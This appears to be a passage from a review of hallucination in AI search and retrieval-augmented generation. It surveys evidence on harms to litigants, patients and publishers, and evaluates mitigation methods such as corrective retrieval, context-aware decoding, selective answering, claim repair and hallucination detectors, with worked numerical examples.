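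The first step in the argument is that people without legal training tend to leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and start from mistaken ideas about the law. Language models do worse on such input and often answer when they should ask for more information. The second step is that these people are less able than a lawyer to notice that a case doesn't exist. Lou and Shin add a small experiment in which three models became less accurate when legal exam questions were degraded in similar ways.

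Both steps are plausible, but together they are only a prediction about real litigants. The effect also depends on what these people would do otherwise. Somebody who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between an imperfect AI answer and a search engine, and may do better with the AI answer. Lou and Shin are concerned that existing benchmarks, which use questions prepared by experts, can't show whether they would.

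In a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the lawyers were overwhelmingly from solo practices or small firms. These lawyers have fewer colleagues to check a draft, but small firms may also account for a larger share of filings, so the sample doesn't establish that their lawyers make more mistakes per filing.

### Health advice

Soon after their launch in 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. Toniolo (2026) notes in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google* that the answers seemed to come from Reddit comments and the satirical site *The Onion*. The answers became famous because they were absurd, which also makes it unlikely that many people followed them.

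In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported errors that were more believable. One Google overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of the right advice. Others gave normal ranges for liver blood tests that could have led seriously ill people to think they were healthy. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the answers linked to reputable sources. It then removed the overviews for some liver test searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wording could still produce one.

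This investigation found advice that doctors and patient charities judged dangerous, but it did not identify patients who followed it. The September 2026 audit, in which many health overviews made statements that physicians had said to avoid, did not identify such patients either. Cases with a known patient are rarer. A 2025 report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He said he had consulted ChatGPT. His doctors never saw the conversation, and nothing suggests that the answer relied on retrieved documents.

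*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to seek care.

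The models neither improved nor clearly worsened results on that second measure. Much of their knowledge didn't reach users, who left out symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful. A similar trial with current AI search and real patients would be far more useful than another collection of screenshots.

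### Do people check the sources?

Most people don't seem to follow the source links in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They didn't necessarily believe every summary. Many searches are too trivial to check, and some users would have looked at the ordinary results instead.

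Experiments suggest that people trust chatbot answers more when they include citations, even random ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this using answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to check, and those who were already suspicious may have been more likely to do so.

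In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) also found that links and citations raised trust in AI answers, even when the links and citations were wrong or invented. They ran a randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search. So people aren't simply gullible about AI, but they take a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. Unsupported claims are therefore more worrying with a citation than without one.

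In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people compared cars using either ordinary search or a tool based on a language model. Those using the tool finished faster and were about as accurate on routine tasks. On a task where the tool gave wrong information, they relied on it too much and did worse than people using ordinary search. The speed and the errors both come from accepting the tool's answers, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

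### Reading less, and changing one's mind

AI search might also narrow what people read. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared ordinary search with conversational search on controversial topics. People using conversational search asked more questions that favored their existing view, and did so even more when the model shared their opinion. In a conversation, people can ask for what they want to hear without seeing the unrequested material that a page of links usually contains. But the main result concerns the questions people asked in a single session, and a one-sided question can still get a balanced answer.

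People may also learn less from a summary. Melumad and Yun (2025) found in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* that people who read AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who read web pages, even when the core facts were the same. The advice they then wrote on the topic was shorter, less original and less likely to persuade others. This loss comes from how people learn, so even perfectly accurate summaries wouldn't prevent it. It matters little for simple lookups, such as finding a phone number.

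Evidence on beliefs is more encouraging. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports randomized trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues with either a chatbot or their own internet searches. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

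Fisher and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that people who used a chatbot with a deliberate partisan slant moved toward its position, including those who supported the other party.

These results are compatible because people tend to move toward what a model argues, so the effect on their beliefs depends on whether it argues for something true. The generators in the earlier experiments behaved similarly, mostly following whatever coherent document they received. However, the slanted chatbots had far stronger instructions than an ordinary search product, and Costello and colleagues' model answered without retrieval. Neither experiment measures how a slight slant in an AI search tool's sources affects its users over several years.

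### Visits to publishers

The effect on publishers doesn't depend on whether the answers are accurate. A correct summary may reduce visits more than a wrong one, because the reader has no reason to look further. In Pew's data, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did, as Toniolo also reports. Google called Pew's method flawed and its queries unrepresentative, and said it hadn't observed significant drops in total traffic to websites.

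The searches with and without summaries in Pew's comparison also differ in other ways. Google shows summaries more often for questions, which often have short answers and might attract fewer clicks anyway. If, for example, the searches with summaries would otherwise have led to clicks in 11% of visits, the summaries caused a fall of 3 percentage points instead of 7. Google could easily measure the effect directly by hiding summaries from randomly chosen users.

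Authoritas, a British company that sells search-optimization software, gave a much larger figure in 2025. It claimed that a site in first place could lose about 79% of its traffic from a search if its link appeared below an AI Overview. This estimate applies to the top result for one query, not to a publisher's total traffic. Authoritas has customers who worry about losing search traffic, and Google disputed its analysis.

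Publishers have complained to courts and regulators about Google's AI Overviews. In October 2025, Italy's federation of newspaper publishers asked its communications regulator to investigate the feature, calling it a "traffic killer" that threatens their income and the diversity of the media. In the United States, the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, brought antitrust suits against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against both in the fall of 2026. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that Mehta noted their claims rested on an "expectation" about how Google would treat them rather than on an agreement. MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026) says the court found that the feature may hurt traffic without violating antitrust law, so the ruling doesn't show that publishers were unharmed.

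Readers may also trust a publisher less when an AI summary of its reporting is wrong. In research the BBC published alongside the 2025 test of news answers, people who saw errors in AI summaries blamed the news organizations as well as the AI developers. This was a survey of how people say they react, so it doesn't show that AI search has reduced trust in any newspaper.

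## Which measures reduce hallucination, and what do they cost?

An operator can try to reduce hallucination before the model answers, while it writes, or after it finishes. Some measures of each kind have reduced errors in tests, but they also withhold correct answers, delete correct text or need extra model calls. Most compare an answer only with the retrieved documents, so they catch few errors that come from the documents themselves.

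### Checking the documents before answering

The first option is to improve the search. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which a well-trained retriever significantly reduced hallucination, especially on subjects outside the training data. Other methods check for a failed search before the results reach the generator.

Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, Corrective RAG, in 2024. A small model, the evaluator, scores each retrieved passage against the question on a scale from −1 to 1. The system then does one of three things:

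- If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold (0.59 for PopQA), the system cuts the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant strips and gives the rest to the generator.
- If every passage scores below a lower threshold (−0.99), it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise, it combines the trimmed passages with web results.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt corrective RAG with free components and the original evaluator. Accuracy rose from 51.4% with plain RAG to 54.4% on PopQA, and from 84.8% to 85.2% on a set of science questions. These gains are small and come from a single run. The plain system also read only the top passage, so part of the improvement may come from the corrective system reading more text.

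The 54.4% also seems to come from a version without a new search. When Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search, accuracy on the uncertain cases rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. Yalavarthi doesn't explain the drop. This reproduction therefore gives some support to filtering passages but hardly any to searching again.

The evaluator appears to work mainly by matching names. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the name "Henry" raised the right article's score the most. A correct page for "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score. This analysis covers only nine examples, but results on the full test sets also suggest that the evaluator works poorly on new kinds of questions. It gave no clear verdict on 88.3% of the science questions. On 40 questions about people's religion, it approved most of the passages, yet the system answered only 5% of the questions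 correctly. An operator would probably have to retrain the evaluator on the kind of questions their own system receives.

Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator to produce special tokens that signal when to search and rate the retrieved passages, without a separate evaluator. This requires retraining the generator, and Mishra and colleagues point out that such self-criticism depends on the model's own fallible judgment.

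*S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a newer system that checks whether the evidence found so far is enough to answer the question, and searches again if it isn't. On HotpotQA, the check accepted insufficient evidence 6.4% of the time and rejected sufficient evidence 31.6% of the time. Its mistakes are therefore mostly the safer kind, but they lead to a needless search in almost a third of the cases where the system could have stopped.

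### Giving the documents more weight

If a model gives a wrong answer from memory instead of using the retrieved passage, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) replaced the right answer in each passage with another name and presented the passage as somebody's opinion. ChatGPT's responses included the substituted name 76.3% of the time with this prompt, compared with 47.7% with ordinary instructions.

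Context-aware decoding changes how the model picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the model both with and without the document and amplifying the difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a word $y$, a context $c$ and a question $q$, the new score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid c,q)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid q)$$

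where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a model answers two questions. For the president of Peru in December 2018, the document correctly names Vizcarra, but the model remembers Kuczynski. For the capital of France, the model remembers Paris, but the document falsely names Lyon. The logits in this table are invented:

| | Vizcarra (right) | Kuczynski (wrong) | Paris (right) | Lyon (wrong) |
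|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| With the document | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If these are the only options, context-aware decoding raises the probability of Vizcarra from 50% to 88%. It also lowers the probability of Paris, the correct answer that the model would have given with ordinary decoding, from 73% to 12%.

In 2023, Shi and colleagues reported a 14.3% gain in factuality for the first LLaMA model on summaries. A later test on question answering was much less favorable. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first checked what each model knew, then gave it a right or a wrong document. The table shows the percentage of responses that exactly matched the correct answer for two of their four main models. ARR is their own method.

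| | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Context-aware | ARR | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Context-aware | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document right, model wrong | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
| Document wrong, model right | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |
| Both right | 64.8 | 21.3 | 76.8 | 86.0 | 36.3 | 88.3 |

These models were nearly always wrong already when given a wrong document, so context-aware decoding could hardly lower their accuracy further. Accuracy fell more when the document was right, which is where the method should help. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because Llama 3 tended to copy whole sentences from the document, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. But Qwen often stopped too early, answering "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

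The tests used a fairly strong setting ($\alpha=1$), and a weaker one would do less damage. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar weakness when answering questions about images. A fixed strength helped when retrieval was good, but results worsened significantly as retrieval deteriorated.

ARR adjusts the strength for every word:

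$$\tau\,\text{logit}(y\mid c,q)+(1-\tau)\,\text{logit}(y\mid q)$$

If the document makes the model more confident in its top choice, $\tau$ is above 1 and the document counts for more. If it makes the model less confident, $\tau$ is below 1 and the model's memory counts for more. In the France example, the document lowers the model's confidence, so $\tau$ might be 0.5, which gives Paris a score of 4 and Lyon 1.5. But the document about Peru also lowers confidence, and with the same $\tau$, Kuczynski beats Vizcarra by 2.5 to 1.5. Confidence is only a rough guide to which source is right, which may be why ARR still gave wrong answers to most questions with a wrong document. On Natural Questions, where the documents were right, ARR lowered Qwen's score from 60.4% to 48.4%.

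Both methods run the model twice for each word and need access to its logits, so they don't work with services that return only text. JuICE, another two-pass method, by Li and colleagues, saves the output of a few attention heads in the first run and adds scaled copies in the second. It can push small open models toward either the document or their memory, even when a false document is coherent. But someone has to choose the direction in advance, which requires knowing which source to trust.

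These methods also address a problem that has probably shrunk. They were developed when models often ignored documents. Current models tend to follow even a single false sentence, so making them follow documents more closely brings little benefit.

### Training models to follow documents or to abstain

Training can make a model follow documents without a second run. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. They again swapped the right answer in each passage for another name. They rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer and penalized it if it gave the original answer or neither.

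After training, Llama 2 7B's chat version gave the passage's answer 94.9% of the time, up from 46.0%, but its score on a set of school math problems fell from 21.7% to 17.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers worked almost as well (92.4%) but lowered the math score to 14.1%. The first method's gains didn't always carry over to more coherent false passages. On one such set, Llama 2 gave the passage's answer less often after training (64.9%, down from 73.5%), while Vicuna, another model, gave it more often (77.1%, up from 67.0%).

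Zhang and colleagues reward the model for repeating a passage that they know to be false, and they call the result "trustworthy". The reward is reasonable if an operator has checked every document, but risky if the model retrieves documents from the open web.

Other training methods target unsupported claims more directly. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, RAG-HAT detects hallucinations in a model's answers, corrects them, and trains the model to prefer the corrected versions. *GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to give supported answers and to abstain together, and argues that earlier methods mostly treated these as separate goals.

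Teaching a model to abstain is harder than it sounds. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved context. In two of the three versions, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. These are the results in percent:

| Training | Musique: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
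|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain RAG) | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Normal answers only | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

Both "I don't know" versions abstained less than the model before fine-tuning and were wrong more often. The paper's introduction says that fine-tuning can lead to more abstention but fewer right answers. That is true only in comparison with the model trained on normal answers, which never abstained.

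The training may have mainly taught the model to give a short answer to everything, since 80% of the examples gave one. Joren and colleagues also saved several versions during training and kept the one with the most right answers, which favors a model that guesses. They describe the training as unstable, and the result comes from one small model from 2024, so a better training method might well succeed.

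### Declining the answers most likely to be wrong

Joren and colleagues had more success with selective answering, which leaves the generator unchanged and decides afterward whether to show its answer. The decision uses two signals, one of which is the model's confidence, $c$. To measure confidence in open models, they had the model write 20 answers to each question and then asked it several times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where that would be too expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

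The other signal, $s$, is 1 if a separate model judges the context sufficient and 0 if not. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, combines the two:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}$$

The system declines to answer if this probability is above a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. With a stricter threshold, it declines 20 more, of which 15 would have been wrong and 5 right:

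| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| With the stricter threshold | 55 | 15 | 30 | 79% |

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $w$ points and declining scores zero, the stricter threshold gains $15w-5$ points. It is therefore an improvement when a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely the case for drug doses but may not be for film trivia.

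Joren and colleagues report that, compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency signal raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10%. Because the comparison is with confidence alone, this gain isn't equivalent to the 12 points in the example. If the system in the example had used confidence alone and withheld 12 wrong and 8 right answers, 74% of the remaining answers would be right, and the sufficiency signal would account for only about 4 of the 12 points.

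The gain varied by model and dataset. It was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, because it got so few questions right that confidence alone already identified most errors.

The open-model version is expensive for everyday use because it samples 20 answers. The sufficiency judge is also fairly large, with 24 billion parameters, and it processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens. If the necessary facts are spread over two chunks, it may label both insufficient. The commercial-model version is much cheaper and seems more practical. With either version, the operator needs a few hundred questions with known answers to set the threshold, and should set it again after changing the generator.

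### Checking each claim and repairing the answer

A system can also check a finished answer claim by claim. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), which uses RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked every unsupported passage. In the paper's system, a detector picks out suspicious answers, and a program splits them into single claims. A second model, the verifier, compares each claim with the source, and the system then deletes, replaces or rewrites the claims that fail.

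In one example, the source says a woman could go to prison for 15 years, and the answer adds that she was arrested on March 26, which the source doesn't mention. Deleting the claim removes both details. The other two methods keep the possible prison term and drop the date.

The detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. According to the human labels, 740 of these contained unsupported text and 176 did not, and the detector missed another 203 answers that did. The table gives the results for the 916 flagged answers. Its last three rows show the percentage of answers in which each judge model still found unsupported content.

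| | Before repair | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

All three judges rank deletion as the best method, but their estimates of how many errors remain differ widely. They also seem too strict, because people found unsupported text in only 81% of the original answers. The ranking of the three methods is therefore much more reliable than any of the percentages.

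The verifier's main drawback was false alarms. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims it could be tested on, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported, so deleting the flagged claims removed more supported claims than unsupported ones. A stricter standard for flagging would raise the share of flagged claims that were unsupported to 46%, but would lower the share of unsupported claims caught to 79%.

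The abstract's 83.5% edit rate for clean answers covers only the 176 that the detector had wrongly flagged. The system left the other 1,581 untouched, so it edited about 8% of all clean answers.

Replacing a claim with source text can go badly wrong, as when the system replaced a false claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint about its menu. The study counts this as kept content and didn't measure whether repaired answers were still complete or useful. Deletion is probably safest for a short list of facts. In a set of instructions, however, a missing step could do more harm than an unsupported remark, so showing the doubtful claim with a warning may be better.

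The checks also take time and computing power. Flagged answers contained almost nine claims on average, and a model with 32 billion parameters had to judge each one. Rewriting an answer requires further model calls and a second check of the new text.

### Detectors, and why they work better on some models

A detector gives all or part of an answer a risk score, and the operator decides how to respond. Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

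Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check names, numbers and noun phrases rather than whole sentences. For each one, their method finds the closest passage in the retrieved text and compares wording, meaning and numbers. The comparison of numbers is the share that the two have in common:

$$\frac{|N(s)\cap N(e)|}{|N(s)\cup N(e)|}$$

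where $N(s)$ is the set of numbers in the phrase and $N(e)$ the set in the evidence. If the answer gives a range of 10–20 mg and the source gives 20–30 mg, the score is 1/3. The method then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best-matching passage or stripping punctuation. Real support should survive these changes, while an accidental match often won't.

Jia and colleagues use these scores to train a model to mark unsupported names and numbers on its own. Its average AUROC was between 79.6% and 87.6% on three older open models, a modest but fairly consistent gain of 2.3 to 3.3 points over the best competing method.

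The approach suits errors such as a wrong date or an invented name. It may work less well for answers that connect the right names in the wrong way. For example, if a passage says that Coldplay headlined a show with Beyoncé as a guest, an answer that makes Beyoncé the headliner is wrong but contains only names from the passage.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested whether unsupported answers are less connected to their sources. The method builds a graph whose nodes are the question, the passages and the sentences of the answer, and links a sentence to a passage when their vectors are similar enough. An answer with many unlinked sentences would be expected to be less well supported.

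As expected, hallucinated answers were slightly less connected for three Llama 2 models, but they were slightly more connected for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. One GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, contained unsupported material but got a perfect score because it followed the wording of the passages so closely.

That is a plausible reason why similarity-based detectors may fail on better models, but there is little evidence of a real reversal. Only about 4% of GPT-4's answers contained a hallucination, which would be around six of its 146 test answers. AUROC was 0.556 overall and close to 0.5 within each group of models. The study provides stronger evidence that this kind of similarity is a poor signal than that GPT-4 hallucinates differently from other models.

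A larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms when the generator rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 40% of the answers are hallucinated, as with Mistral 7B in RAGTruth, 84% of the flags are correct. If 4.4% are hallucinated, as with GPT-4, only 27% of the flags are correct. At the lower rate, staff who review the flags will spend most of their time on good answers and may start to ignore the detector.

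The right threshold can also differ between collections. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) notes that the same threshold might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another, and proposes setting it by conformal prediction. For example, the operator could collect 99 known hallucinations from the system and set the threshold so that the detector flags the 95 with the highest risk scores. The detector would then have at least a 95% chance of catching a new hallucination, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. This method doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak detector may have to flag nearly everything to meet the target.

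A detector that takes more computing power isn't always better. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained theirs five times at each of two sizes, and one run at each size produced no usable output. In the remaining runs, the model with 13 billion parameters scored only slightly higher than the one with 7 billion (78.8 against 74.8 out of 100), and the difference could be due to chance.

Delay is hard to compare across studies. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that reads the internal activity of a small separate model while it processes the answer, so it works even if the generator is closed. The paper lists one rival's time on an old consumer graphics card and others' times on a data center chip, and warns against comparing these figures. Running two detectors at once took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone. An operator should measure delay on their own hardware. Any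 method that needs the complete answer also prevents the system from showing text as the model writes it, which users may notice more than the computing time.

### Citations that a reader can check

Citations leave the checking to readers, which takes little effort from the operator but a lot from the reader. The two annotators in the study by Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim. At that speed, a reader would need more than an hour to check the 13 claims in an average Google AI Overview. Most web claims are easier to check than claims about research papers, but few people will check that many for one search.

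Operators can reduce this work by linking each claim to the exact sentence that supports it and showing that sentence next to the answer. They can also run the checks from the previous sections on each claim and its citation before showing them. Models with web search misreport real sources far more often than they invent references, and people tend to trust cited answers without opening the sources. A system that verifies only that sources exist could therefore make readers more confident without making the answers much more faithful.

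### Evidence from a system in use

Most of the results above come from benchmarks. *K-FinHallu* (2026) includes data from a RAG service that a Korean financial company was already running. Assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind, including outdated documents and answers that were too long. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224. Applying that proportion to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 answers. This assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged answers and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the rest.

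Of the 224 hallucinations, 65 were "false acceptances", presumably answers that the system should have declined, and 11 were "false refusals". If that reading is right, the service answered too readily about six times as often as it declined too readily, so selective answering seems a good fit. However, the data doesn't compare the service with and without such a measure, so it shows the need for one but not the benefit.

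### When the document itself is wrong

Suppose a drug's correct maximum daily dose is 30 mg, but a retrieved page lists 45 mg. Corrective RAG's evaluator would probably approve the page, since it is about the right drug. The page also counts as sufficient context, because it contains a plausible answer. Context-aware decoding and training to follow documents both make the model more likely to repeat the 45 mg. Claim and entity checks would then pass the answer, since the number matches the source. A citation would show the reader where the number came from, but the cited page contains the same error.

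Methods that also use the model's own knowledge have some chance of catching the wrong dose. If the model has retained the correct dose from training, its confidence in 45 mg may be low enough that a selective answering method declines to answer. ARR recovered 16% to 33% of the answers in cases like this. For current commercial models, a plain instruction to use their own knowledge may work better. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models given this instruction adopted few false statements.

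Instructing the model to disagree with retrieved documents when they seem wrong can also lead it to add claims that no document supports. Whether to use this instruction depends on whether the documents or the model are more reliable. A hospital that maintains its own dosing guidelines should have the model follow them strictly and focus on keeping them correct. For a tool that searches the open web, it is safer to let the model disagree with a page, provided that it tells the user when it does.
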